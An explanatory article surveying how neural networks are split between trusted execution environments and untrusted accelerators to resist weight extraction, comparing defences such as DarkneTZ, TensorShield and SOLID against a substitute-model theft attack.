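# Partitioning neural networks between secure hardware, device and cloud to resist extraction

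## Why a model is split between trusted and untrusted hardware

Partitioned inference is a way of running a neural network on a machine whose owner should not get a copy of the network. A protected region of the processor, or a server the developer controls, computes part of the network, and the machine's fast but exposed hardware computes the rest.

A firm might fine-tune an openly available language model on its own insurance records and ship the result inside a phone app. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI on mobile devices, lists user privacy, quicker answers and service without a network connection as reasons to run a model on the phone. But the user can break into the phone's operating system and copy whatever is in memory, including the model's weights. Encrypting the model file does not solve this, because the processor has to work on decrypted weights. *TZ-LLM*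 (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study which found that most mobile apps do not encrypt the file, and that attackers can still extract the decrypted weights from memory when apps do encrypt it.

Researchers call the model the firm started from, or a close relative of it, the *public model*. The *victim model* is the firm's private, fine-tuned version, and the *surrogate model* is the attacker's copy. Researchers judge the surrogate by how well it does the victim's task or how often it reproduces the victim's outputs. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on on-device inference and found that about half of the defences address intellectual property theft of this kind, compared with roughly a quarter of the attack papers.

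### What a trusted execution environment provides

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode or chip region whose code and data neither the device's owner nor its operating system should be able to read or change. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a reference text from an industry body, the Confidential Computing Consortium, calls for assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter data in use, or alter the running code. Many TEEs also offer attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what code it has loaded and a remote party checks the signature before trusting that code. In the phone example, the firm would release the key that decrypts its model only after this check.

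Commercial TEEs differ in how much of a system they protect. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program, called an enclave, from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Intel now presents SGX as a data-centre technology, so SGX timings in a paper about phones may not reflect performance on phones. Arm's TrustZone, the usual TEE on phones, divides the whole processor into a normal world, which runs Android or another full operating system, and a small secure world. According to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2021), software in the normal world can never see secure resources. Confidential virtual machines, such as those created by Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protect an entire virtual computer from the cloud company that hosts it. Existing software runs in them almost unchanged, but the user has to trust the whole operating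 system inside.

Designers of partitioned models assume that whatever happens inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) is secret and correct, so their security arguments concern only what happens outside it.

### Why the whole model does not go inside

The obvious design puts the entire network in the TEE, and early systems did so. Speed was the objection. The figure that later papers repeat, a slowdown of up to 50 times, goes back to Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*. They ran image classifiers entirely inside an SGX enclave on a desktop processor, using a single thread, and set the result against an unprotected Nvidia Titan XP graphics card. They put the card's throughput at 50 times the enclave's or more. (The "at least" had become "up to" by the time Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, cited it.)

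That number combines the effects of several limitations. A general-purpose processor multiplies matrices more slowly than a graphics card, with or without an enclave. SGX in 2018 also had very little protected memory, and Tramèr and Boneh got no noticeable gain from extra threads. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of protection by running Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on the same recent Intel server chip with and without it. SGX added about 5 to 6% overhead, and TDX about 6 to 11%. This suggests that, at least on a modern server, the larger slowdown comes from losing the accelerator rather than from isolation itself.

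Shielding a whole model on a phone can mean running it on the CPU instead of the neural processor (NPU), a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks, and this is much slower. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexServe*, timed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on a development board with a mobile-class NPU. Processing a prompt of 128 tokens (a token is a word or fragment of a word) took 1.94 seconds of computation on the NPU in the normal world and 30.06 seconds on the CPU in the secure world. With a 512-token prompt and a similar model, Wang and colleagues measured 164 seconds on the CPU. They also found that the NPU sped up the reading of the prompt 12.5 times but the generation of each later token only 1.3 times, so the user of a fully shielded model mostly notices the slowdown before the first word appears.

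Phone manufacturers assign the NPU to the normal world at startup because ordinary apps need it too, for tasks such as photo retouching and text recognition. Moving it between the normal and secure worlds means restarting its driver each time, and the driver that Wang and colleagues examined depends on some 60,000 lines of code that the secure world would then have to trust. Both Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues built ways around this. On servers, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) points to newer hardware, such as Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, that can run large models entirely under protection. Where such hardware is available, there is much less reason to split a model. The partitioning literature is about machines that lack it, which combine a slow trusted processor with a fast *untrusted accelerator* whose memory and computations the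 attacker can watch.

On these machines, the designer keeps a *shielded part* of the model in the TEE and runs an *offloaded part* on the accelerator. The interface between them is the *boundary*, and the attacker sees everything that crosses it.

### Where the weights and the arithmetic are

Where to split a network depends on its components. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a stack of similar blocks. Most of each block is linear layers, which multiply the data by a matrix of trained weights. They produce the queries, keys and values that the attention mechanism uses, project its output, and make up most of the feed-forward network that follows. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, locate the proprietary parameters in these layers. Attention also multiplies representations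 of tokens with one another, which uses no trained weights but requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. The other operations take little computation. They are softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, normalisation, which rescales the numbers, and activation functions, which apply a nonlinear function to each number so that the stack isn't equivalent to a single linear map.

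A linear layer computes

Y = XW

where X is the input, with one row per token, W is the weight matrix and Y is the output. This notation holds from here on. Many layers also add a constant vector, the bias, which the formula omits. Image classifiers fit the same form, since a convolution is a matrix product once its input has been suitably rearranged.

Multiplying by the weights takes far more computation than applying an activation function. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, and multiplying it by an X of 128 tokens takes about 2.1 billion multiplications. An activation function then processes each of the 524,288 numbers in Y once, and it has no weights. Tramèr and Boneh measured VGG16, an older image classifier, on one processor thread and found that the non-linear steps accounted for about 1.5% of the computation.

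Computing XW is the heavy step, so it benefits most from being sent to the accelerator while the lighter steps stay in the TEE, but sending it also exposes the secret weights W. A designer can respond by keeping a few well-chosen weights in the TEE, disguising the weights before they leave, or arranging the training so that the weights outside were never secret.

Splitting the model this way also causes heavy data traffic between the TEE and the untrusted hardware. Computationally light steps sit between the linear ones, so data may have to leave the TEE and return at every layer. In Slalom, running VGG16 on a single image moved more than 50 megabytes between the two.

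### Weights, inputs and correct answers

A system that splits a network between trusted and untrusted hardware may be designed to hide the weights W from the device's owner, to hide the user's input X from whoever runs the accelerator, or to check that the accelerator returned the right Y. Readers can easily credit a system with a protection it never attempted. Slalom, for example, uses its TEE to hide the input and check the product, but it gives the untrusted processor the weights in the clear. This suits the setting Tramèr and Boneh had in mind, where a cloud server already owns the model or runs a public one, and a remote customer wants privacy and a correct answer.

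On a phone, these roles are reversed. The user typed the input, while the weights belong to the firm. Hiding the data can still matter, because someone who sees a layer's input X and output Y for enough different inputs can solve Y = XW for the weights W. A design meant only to protect weights may therefore also have to disguise the activations, the intermediate data that pass between layers.

### The usual attacker

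In *Confidential Deep Learning*, VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019) described the adversary for the phone case as a user who controls the operating system, memory and storage, and can obtain anything that is ever unencrypted within the normal world's reach. In later work, Zhang and colleagues also let the attacker work out the victim's architecture, download the public model it came from, and make a limited number of queries to the victim, fewer than 1% of the number of examples in its training set. Zhou and colleagues set a similar query limit and let the attacker record every matrix and every piece of data that crosses the boundary. The attacker only needs a surrogate that performs about as well as the victim, not an exact copy of each weight.

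Of the things the attacker is assumed to know, the public model matters most. The victim model was fine-tuned from its weights, so an attacker who has it starts with a model that already resembles the victim. Designers who tested their schemes only against attackers starting from nothing therefore used the wrong threat model. It is realistic to assume the attacker has the public model, since the firm itself downloaded it from a public page.

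Zhou and colleagues assume an *honest-but-curious* attacker, meaning that the device's owner lets the software run as designed and only watches. This is rather generous to the defender, because somebody with full control of a phone can also feed the TEE chosen inputs or wrong results from the accelerator and observe its response. A proof or experiment against a passive observer may not hold against an active one. The threat model in *Amulet* (2025), a design for protecting models on laptops and phones, covers chosen inputs.

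Nearly all of this work, including that of VanNostrand and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues, excludes side channels, which are traces such as timing, power use or memory access patterns from which an outsider can infer what a TEE is doing. The Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges that a TEE's confidentiality depends on there being no exploitable side channel, and that academic researchers have demonstrated such attacks on certain TEEs. Wang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not encrypt it, an awkward assumption when the suspected thief owns the phone. Still, these exclusions separate the question of whether the TEE is secure from the question of whether the split would protect the model even if it were. Attacks on partitioning mostly concern the second question and do not involve breaking any hardware.

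### The two baselines

Even a perfect TEE cannot stop an attacker from collecting the app's answers and training a copy of the model on them, because the app has to answer its user. Partitioning cannot prevent this either, and is not meant to. The stated aim in *Amulet* is that an attacker should learn no more than they could from the model's answers alone.

An attacker's result against a partitioned model falls between two baselines. The *black-box baseline* is the result when the trusted execution environment (TEE) shields the whole model and only its outputs are visible. The *white-box baseline* is the result when every weight is visible, so the attacker can copy the model directly. The designer wants the attacker's result to be as close as possible to the black-box baseline.

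Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of stolen models with and without shielding, using ResNet18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 categories. With all weights exposed, the stolen model classified 81.63% of test images correctly. With the whole model shielded, the attacker's surrogate reached 15.41%. A partition that held the attacker to about 16% would protect the model about as well as full shielding with a fraction of the delay, while one that let the attacker reach 80% would slow the app and give almost no protection.

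The 15% is low partly because the experiment restricts the attacker. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so a query budget under 1% of that means fewer than 500 queries, or fewer than five per category. Zhang and colleagues note that black-box theft usually takes tens of thousands of queries. They also assume that the victim model returns only a label, without probabilities, as did all 24 popular Android apps they inspected. A device owner with months of unlimited queries could do better than 15% without using the offloaded weights.

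The lowest attack accuracy that partitioning can achieve also depends on the task. For the same network on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the attacker reached 45.41% with black-box access and 90.78% with all weights exposed. An attack accuracy of 50% would therefore be close to the best possible protection on UTKFace but a serious leak on CIFAR-100.

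## Shielding selected layers or weights

In the simplest partitioned design, the firm fine-tunes its model as usual and then chooses which layers or weights to put in the TEE. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the two parts together compute what the whole model would have computed. Choosing what to shield is the hard part, and researchers have proposed several rules for it, some of them nearly opposite.

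### One inference through DarkneTZ

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) puts the last layers of an image classifier inside TrustZone. In a network of L layers, layers 1 to l run in the normal world and layers l+1 to L run in the secure world. A normal-world program reads the model from storage and loads the unshielded layers into ordinary memory. The shielded layers are encrypted on the device, so the program can pass them to the TEE but cannot read them. The TEE decrypts them with a key from its own secure storage.

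Suppose the user then gives the app a photograph. Each layer i computes

Xᵢ = f(Xᵢ₋₁Wᵢ + bᵢ)

where X₀ is the photograph, Wᵢ and bᵢ are the layer's weights and bias, and f is its activation function. While layers 1 to l run, the device's owner can read all their weights and every intermediate result up to Xₗ. The normal world then copies Xₗ into a buffer that both worlds share, which is the boundary. The TEE takes it from there and computes the remaining layers, and the owner sees none of their weights or intermediate results. Finally the TEE normalises the scores and writes the prediction back to the shared buffer, where the owner can read it.

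So each photograph gives the owner an input to the shielded part and the matching output. Anyone with such pairs can train substitutes for layers l+1 to L, which is a smaller task than learning the whole network.

Early layers of an image classifier tend to learn general features, such as colours, that transfer well to other tasks. Later layers become specific to the task and, according to Mo and colleagues, retain more about individual training examples, so there is more reason to hide them. Mo and colleagues tested this with *membership inference*, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Against AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100, the attack had a precision of 84.7% with every layer exposed. With the last layer in the TEE, precision fell to 51.1%, about the same as random guessing. Shielding the first layers instead made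 no significant difference.

This is good evidence about membership inference, but Mo and colleagues did not test model theft. Their timing charts count softmax and the loss calculation together as the last layer, and neither contains trained weights. A firm that used this lowest-overhead setting to prevent model theft would therefore hide no weights.

Shielding only the last layer raised the processor time for an inference by about 3%. The 10% overhead in the paper's abstract is for *training* with as many layers as the TEE could hold. A single inference in that configuration took up to ten times as much processor time, mostly because the TEE had to start its software and allocate memory. Later inferences did not repeat these steps.

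### First layers, large weights and critical layers

Serdab, a framework for spreading a network over several enclaves, shields the first layers. Zhang and colleagues represented it in their benchmark of these schemes by putting the first four layers in the TEE. The reason usually given is that early layers contain general information. Mo and colleagues also describe an older privacy argument for cloud services, that the outputs of early layers can reveal the user's input, so a server should process them inside an enclave. Neither reason fits the phone app very well, because the user already has the input and general features are the ones a public model is most likely to supply anyway.

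Magnitude selects individual weights instead of layers. In the configuration that Zhang and colleagues took from its designers, the TEE holds the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, along with the activation functions. A layer's weights can be divided in this way because matrix multiplication distributes over addition:

XW = XW_large + XW_rest

The TEE can compute the first term and the accelerator the second. Weights far from zero affect the output more than weights near zero, so removing the largest ones should badly damage a stolen copy. But hiding a large weight protects very little if fine-tuning barely changed it from its value in the public model.

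AegisDNN shields the layers most critical to correct output. Zhang and colleagues class it with designs that shield intermediate layers. Selecting layers by criticality makes sense against tampering, since errors in those layers would do the most harm. It is less suited to preventing theft, because a layer can be essential to the output and still be easy for an attacker to relearn or download. SOTER, in the same class, picks intermediate layers at random and disguises the layers it offloads. Random selection avoids a fixed pattern, but anyone watching the normal world can see which layers are missing.

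### Scoring tensors by their difference from the public model

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, tried to correct for both problems, that important weights may be easy to relearn and that they may already be public. Their unit is the tensor, here the block of weights belonging to one linear or convolutional operation. Each tensor k gets a score

Iₖ = [Σᵢ (1/n)(∂L/∂wᵢ)Δwᵢ] × [1 − cos(f(victimₖ), f(publicₖ))]

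In the first bracket, L is the training loss (not the number of layers), wᵢ is one of the tensor's n weights, and Δwᵢ is the latest change to that weight in training. The product of gradient and change estimates how much the update contributed to reducing the loss. Dividing by n stops tensors from scoring highly just because they have many weights.

The second bracket compares the victim with the public model. The function f is Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that a classification depends on. The cosine measures how similar the two models' heat maps are, with 1 meaning the same pattern. In a hypothetical example, a tensor with an importance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.03. Another with an importance of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.4 scores 0.12, so it goes into the TEE first.

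The score determines the order of shielding but not how much to shield. To decide that, the defender simulates a thief who copies the offloaded tensors into the public model and trains the resulting surrogate on a small set of the victim model's answers. The defender aims to shield enough that the surrogate's accuracy is within one percentage point of what a thief would achieve against a fully shielded model. Training a surrogate typically takes 100 epochs (passes through the data), so repeating this for every possible cutoff would take far too long.

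Sun and colleagues found that the start of training in a simulated theft shows whether partial shielding will protect a model as well as full shielding. In a trial with VGG16, shielding the top nine or ten tensors made the thief's loss fall at nearly the same rate as under full shielding, while shielding seven did not. The defender can therefore stop each simulation early, after 10.9 epochs on average and 20 at most. Once the defender finds a number of shielded tensors that matches full shielding, they reduce the protected share of each layer, stopping just before the protection weakens.

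For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, this procedure shielded about 8% of the weights and held the attacker to roughly the black-box baseline. Shielding four deep layers, chosen as in DarkneTZ, hid over 85% of the weights but still failed to secure the model, so the number of hidden weights is evidently a poor guide to protection. Averaged across four image classifiers and four datasets, model-stealing attacks on TensorShield achieved 1.03 times the accuracy they did under full shielding, and membership-inference attacks achieved the same accuracy.

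On a phone-class development board, TensorShield ran on average 4.32 times as fast as a system that runs the whole model inside the TEE. The headline speedup of up to 25.35 times is over a design that masks every linear layer. One ResNet18 inference on the small CIFAR-100 images took 0.124 seconds, compared with 0.299 seconds in the TEE alone. With larger images, it took 0.863 seconds, compared with 3.821. Part of the gain on larger images comes from running some critical tensors in disguised form on the graphics processor, so not all shielded tensors are processed inside the TEE.

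These are the strongest results for any selection rule on image classifiers, and the simulated attacker has the public model. However, Sun and colleagues chose the tensors by simulating a standard query-based theft method, then tested the protection against the same method with the usual small query budget. An attacker with a better training recipe might be more successful. The heat maps are also specific to images, and Sun and colleagues leave language models to future work.

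### Which parts of a language model to hide

Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *SecureInfer*, chose parts of a transformer by type instead of position, weighing how exposed each component is to extraction against how much computation it needs. Their placement table puts the following inside an SGX enclave:

- the linear layers that produce queries, keys and values
- the multiplications within attention
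- the linear layers of the feed-forward network
- any LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trained weights added to a frozen model

The graphics card gets the activation functions, the additions and the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

That is nearly the reverse of the usual arrangement, which sends the heavy linear layers to the accelerator. It also conflicts with the abstract, where Nayan and colleagues put the non-linear layers inside the enclave and send other matrix multiplications to the graphics card in encrypted form. Their prototype, a Llama 2 variant with four layers, generated 8.44 tokens per second, compared with 1.81 when run entirely in the enclave and 17.40 when run entirely on the card. A speedup that large over the enclave alone is easier to explain if much of the matrix arithmetic ran on the card, as in the abstract.

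The security test provides little evidence for or against the placement. Nayan and colleagues had an attacker query the model and train a smaller one on its answers. The copy matched 82.6% of tokens without a defence and 56.4% with SecureInfer. But SecureInfer also randomly perturbs the model's outputs, which probably caused the drop. The attacker used only those outputs, and moving weights between an enclave and a graphics card doesn't change them.

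*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a more informative experiment on language models. In its setting, a vendor installs a closed model on a customer's own machines, for instance in a hospital that cannot send records to an outside service. The customer should be able to fine-tune most of the model without being able to copy all of it. The paper's system, SOLID, hides the first few layers.

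In their attack, the thief knows the architecture and all the offloaded weights, fills the hidden layers with random values, and trains on the victim's answers to 51,000 prompts. The measure is the replica's benchmark score as a percentage of the victim's, averaged over a range of tests. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, results with all layers retrained were:

| Hidden part | Replica's score relative to the victim |
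|---|---|
| Last layer | 77.9% |
| First two of 80 layers (SOLID) | 21.9% |
| Whole model | 22.8% |

Hiding two early layers, about 2.5% of the parameters, thus worked as well as hiding everything. (The paper's text gives 1.25% in one place, which would be a single layer.) More data barely helped the attacker against SOLID. On the 7-billion-parameter version, going from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the replica's score only from 25.3% to 25.8%, compared with a rise from 86.5% to 96.9% when only the last layer was hidden.

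The location of the hidden layer mattered more in some models than in others, and hiding the first layers was not always best. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, hiding any single layer before roughly the fourteenth kept the replica near 20%, while hiding a later layer protected less. In the smaller Phi-2, only hiding the first pair of layers worked. In the still smaller OPT-350M, the best layers to hide were in the middle.

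Huang and colleagues use a quick test to decide how many layers to hide. They randomise the first layer and measure the model's average loss before any retraining, then repeat this with the first two layers, and so on, until the loss reaches 95% of its value with every layer randomised. In the four larger models they checked, this loss closely predicted how poorly the later attack would perform, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98, but in OPT-350M it predicted very little.

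They also offer a proof, for an idealised transformer made only of attention layers and infinitely deep. Each layer doubles whatever the representations of all tokens have in common, and multiplies the differences between tokens by at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1. Suppose the attacker's replacement layer, with weights that are partly random, is at a fraction α of the depth. If

α < log₂(2/(1 + β))

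then the differences become negligible and every token ends up with the same representation. With β = 0.5, the threshold is about 41% of the way up. Unfortunately the same growth rates apply to the untouched victim, which would also collapse for almost any input. The proof does not explain why the victim works and the replica fails, so the case for early layers has to rest on the experiments.

The results of those experiments depend heavily on the attacker starting the shielded layers from random values. An attacker with a related public model would use its layers instead. Even the 22.8% for full shielding comes from an attacker who retrains 70 billion parameters from scratch on 51,000 examples. That replica scored essentially zero on mathematics and code, and earned most of its points on multiple-choice tests, where guessing helps. The result may apply to a vendor whose model has no public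 relative, but it is much weaker evidence about the fine-tuned insurance model in the phone app.

### What the rules have in common

The table compares five of the rules with the tests their designers ran.

| Rule | What is shielded | Rationale | Original evaluation | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ, Mo and colleagues | Last layers | They retain most about training examples | Membership inference on image classifiers | Controls the normal world |
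| Magnitude, as described by Zhang and colleagues | Largest 1% of weights, plus activation functions | Large weights affect the output most | Attack experiments | Has no public pretrained weights or public data |
| TensorShield, Sun and colleagues | High-scoring tensors, about 8% of weights in one ResNet18 | They matter to the task and differ from the public model | Theft and membership inference on image classifiers | Has the public model and a small query budget |
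| SecureInfer, Nayan and colleagues | Attention and feed-forward linear layers, adapters | They are the components most exposed to extraction | Copying from outputs, with the outputs perturbed | Has user-level access and queries the model |
| SOLID, Huang and colleagues | First one or two layers | Early layers are hardest to relearn | Replicas of five language models | Has the offloaded weights but starts hidden layers at random |

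DarkneTZ recommends shielding the last layers of the network and SOLID the first, because they address different threats. DarkneTZ is concerned with traces of individual training records, and SOLID with an attacker's ability to do the victim's task. Hiding only the last layer is a poor defense against the second threat, because the earlier layers still work and the attacker has only one layer left to train.

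Training does not guarantee that a model's private information ends up in places a designer can identify and remove, but every rule in the table depends on this. Zhang and colleagues point out that these schemes partition the model after training it, so the private data has already updated the weights that go to the accelerator. The insurance firm's records would have left traces in the offloaded layers too, and an attacker with the public model can combine those layers with public replacements for the missing ones.

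## Rebuilding shielded layers from public pretrained weights

An attacker who wants the insurance firm's model doesn't have to break into the TEE if they can find substitutes for the layers inside it. For almost every layer the firm has hidden, the public model has one of the same shape that anyone can download. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that uses these public layers and tested it against five kinds of partition in a benchmark presented at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

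### The substitute-model attack

The attacker works out the victim's architecture from the offloaded layers and the model's outputs, then downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture. To create the initial surrogate, they copy every offloaded weight into the matching place in the public model and keep the public weights for the shielded layers. They then run a small number of inputs through the app, record the labels it returns, and train the surrogate on those pairs.

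Fine-tuning turns a layer's public weights W_pub into

W_vic = W_pub + Δ

The attacker has W_vic exactly for each offloaded layer. For a shielded layer they have W_pub, so they are missing only Δ. An attacker who starts the shielded layers from random values, as in the tests of SOLID, is missing all of W_vic for those layers.

The attack works because Δ is usually small. Some of the evidence comes from ShadowNet, a defence that adds random masks to a convolutional layer's filters (blocks of weights that each detect one pattern) and shuffles them before sending them to the accelerator. Zhang and colleagues removed the masks, compared each shuffled filter with all the public model's filters in the same layer, and assigned it the position of the nearest one. This placed more than 95% of filters correctly, which means that even after the victim models had trained for 100 epochs, nearly every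 filter was still closer to its own starting point than to any other filter's.

Small changes can still matter a great deal. The black-box attacker has the public model too, and reached only 15.41% on ResNet18 with CIFAR-100. Anything well above that has to come from the private weights on the accelerator. If the firm shields only the last layer, for instance, the attacker receives a network that has already learned to tell the private categories apart. A few hundred labelled images are then enough to train a new last layer. (The public model's last layer is of little use here, since it sorts images into different categories.)

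### Five defences under the same attack

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15 designs and set five aside. Slalom, DarKnight and GINN do not protect against model theft, Goten needs two TEEs, and eNNclave loses too much accuracy. They sorted the other ten into five classes and tested one design from each, configured as its own paper describes:

- **Last layers:** DarkneTZ, with the final classification layer in the TEE.
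- **First layers:** Serdab, with the first four layers in the TEE.
- **Largest weights:** Magnitude, with the top 1% of weights and the activation functions in the TEE.
- **Intermediate layers:** SOTER, with a random 20% of layers in the TEE and the rest multiplied by a secret number.
- **Activation functions only:** ShadowNet, with every convolutional layer offloaded in disguised form.

The victims were image classifiers fine-tuned from public models. The main results cover AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, and an appendix covers ResNet34 and VGG19. Each was trained on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and UTKFace (faces sorted into four racial categories). The query budget of under 1% of the training set meant fewer than 200 queries for UTKFace.

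*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study by largely the same group, reports averages across all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives one example and both sets of averages, which show surrogate accuracy as a multiple of the black-box baseline.

| Defence | Surrogate accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | Average multiple, 12 main cases | Average multiple, all 20 cases |
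|---|---|---|---|
| None (white-box baseline) | 81.63% | 4.28 | 4.57 |
| DarkneTZ | 70.11% | 3.92 | 4.27 |
| Serdab | 78.01% | 4.03 | 4.10 |
| Magnitude | 74.84% | 3.91 | 3.85 |
| SOTER | 79.28% | 3.76 | 4.20 |
| ShadowNet | 78.51% | 4.28 | 4.56 |
| Whole model in TEE (black-box baseline) | 15.41% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the paper's headline result, surrogates reached 3.76 to 3.92 times the black-box baseline, compared with 4.24 times when every weight was exposed (the white-box case). That range leaves out Serdab and ShadowNet, which protected models less well, and the white-box figure varies slightly within the paper. The reported ShadowNet averages also look too high, since the individual results average 3.98 over 12 cases and 4.39 over 20. These issues don't change the overall result much. In the ResNet18 example, the attacks closed 83% to 96% of the gap between the black-box and white-box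 baselines.

A surrogate this good also helps with other attacks. Zhang and colleagues used the surrogates to make adversarial images, which contain small changes intended to cause a wrong classification, and tried them on the victims. Images made with the surrogate of a DarkneTZ-protected model fooled the victim at least 95% of the time in all 20 cases. With a black-box surrogate, the rate was between 4% and 27%. (The Serdab results for this test repeat those of another measure, apparently by mistake.)

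Membership inference improved too. The app returns only labels, but an attacker who owns a surrogate can read the surrogate's confidence scores and use them to guess which records the victim trained on. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, this attack was right 63.27% of the time against DarkneTZ, compared with 50% for random guessing. In Mo and colleagues' own test, on the same architecture and dataset, shielding the last layer had reduced the attack to about chance. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, DarkneTZ lowered the attack's accuracy only from 82.75% to 81.10%. These victims were easy targets, though, because they had nearly memorised their training data. The ResNet18 model classified 99.99% of its training images correctly but only 61.69% of new ones.

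A few defences held in particular cases. With ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, Magnitude kept the attacker to 14.31%, close to the black-box baseline of 12.07%. With the same network on UTKFace, the attacker scored 45.87%, slightly below the baseline. But with the smaller ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the attacker reached 89.92% under the same setting. A firm could not have predicted these differences from the rule alone.

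### How much must be shielded

The obvious fix is to put more of the model in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues tested this by increasing the shielded part step by step and repeating the attack each time. They were looking for the configuration C that minimises

Utility(C), subject to |Security(C) − Security_black| < Δ

Security(C) is the attacker's result, Security_black is the black-box baseline, and Δ here is the tolerated difference between them. Utility(C) is the percentage of the model's additions and multiplications that take place in the TEE, so lower values are better despite the name. They left out ShadowNet, which has no such setting to adjust.

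The table summarises the 20 cases reported by Li and colleagues.

| Order of shielding | Average share needed against theft | Lowest share | Cases that needed the whole model | Average share needed against membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the last layer backwards | 82.73% | 37.46% | 12 of 20 | 20.97% |
| From the first layer forwards | 93.50% | 38.55% | 17 of 20 | 71.30% |
| Largest weights first | 82.18% | 5.22% | 9 of 20 | 53.21% |
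| Random intermediate layers | 97.02% | 60.69% | 17 of 20 | 45.98% |

In 55 of the 80 combinations, only full shielding brought theft down to the baseline. Even going by the averages, there is little reason to split the model. Zhang and colleagues assume the TEE is about 30 times slower than a graphics card. At that ratio, keeping 82% of the computation inside would save only about 17% of the running time compared with full shielding, before counting the time spent moving data across the boundary.

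The last column supports DarkneTZ's choice of layers for stopping membership inference, the threat it was designed against. Shielding from the last layer backwards needed the least computation to stop this attack, although the amount ranged from 3% to 55%, and shielding only one layer was often not enough.

The share of computation that must be shielded also differs between models. Shielding the largest weights first protected ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 with 20.35% of the computation in the TEE, but ResNet18 needed 100% on the same dataset. On UTKFace, shielding from the last layer backwards took about 37% for both ResNets, 69% for VGG16 and 76% for VGG19. UTKFace was often the easiest dataset to protect, possibly because its four broad categories leave the attacker less to gain over a baseline already near 46%.

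Some of the 100% figures probably overstate what is needed. Magnitude and SOTER had no settings between 90% and 100%, so "100%" means only that 90% was not enough. The black-box baseline is also noisy. TEESlice, the design that Zhang and colleagues propose instead, offloads only public weights, which reveal nothing private. Even so, surrogates built against it averaged 1.23 times the baseline over the 12 main cases, and for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 the attacker scored 31.40% rather than 19.88%. Differences of that size can evidently come from the attacker's choice of starting network or from chance. A search that requires a close match to the baseline may therefore keep adding layers to the TEE after the real leak has stopped, but this noise cannot explain surrogates that score 70 or 80%.

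### A smaller share, found by searching

TensorShield is the main challenge to the idea that almost all of a model has to go into the TEE. Sun and colleagues, a separate group, assumed the same kind of attacker and confirmed that the older schemes leak, since TensorShield lowered theft accuracy by 28.54% on average compared with shielding whole layers as Serdab and DarkneTZ do. But they held the attacker to about the black-box baseline on ResNet18 with CIFAR-100 while shielding only about 8% of the weights. For the same model and dataset, Zhang and colleagues had needed to shield 100% when starting from either end of the network, and 94.71% when starting with the largest weights.

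Both results can be right if the tensors that matter are scattered through the network. Filling the TEE from one end of the network would then cover all of them only once nearly everything else was inside too. The benchmark tested four orders for hiding a model's parts, so its results don't rule out a small set of such tensors that none of those orders would isolate.

TensorShield does not provide a fixed rule either, so the defender has to score the tensors and simulate thefts for each new model. Zhang and colleagues had dismissed this kind of case-by-case search because covering the many combinations of models and datasets would take too much computation. Sun and colleagues' contribution was largely to reduce that computation.

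Other recent designs try to make the offloaded weights useless as a starting point for an attacker. TSQP sends the accelerator 8-bit versions of the weights and keeps in the TEE the scaling factors needed to interpret the results. According to Huang and colleagues, it also makes the exposed parameters less similar to the originals, to hinder an attacker who compares them with a public model. *Amulet* reports that ArrowCloak, which disguises the directions of weight vectors, runs about 1.5 times slower than TSQP. An attacker facing such defences has to undo the disguise before starting the substitute-model attack, and the outcome depends on how much resemblance to the public model remains.

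As Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe it, MirrorNet instead runs a backbone model outside the TEE and a lighter companion inside, which corrects the backbone's output. Li and colleagues object that the backbone still leaks some private information. They make a similar objection to NNSplitter, which learns what weights to hide and leaves the others in plain form. Li and colleagues did not run the attack on either design, so their criticisms of the architecture give little indication of how accurate a stolen copy would be.

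### When the attack should work less well

Every victim in the benchmark came from a public model that the attacker also had. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker who had only a distant relative of that model, or none at all. If a firm trains its model from scratch and never releases an earlier version, the attacker has no public layers to fill the gaps. The SOLID experiments are closer to that situation, and in them hiding two early layers worked about as well as hiding the whole model. How quickly the attack weakens between these extremes is an open question that matters to firms that download a public model and then train it heavily on their own data.

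Keeping the name of the public model secret probably wouldn't help much. If fine-tuned filters stay close enough to the originals that a simple distance measure can match them, an attacker could compare the offloaded layers with a handful of popular models and pick the nearest. The architecture is also hard to hide because most of it runs on hardware the attacker controls. For the phone app, it seems fair to assume that the attacker knows both.

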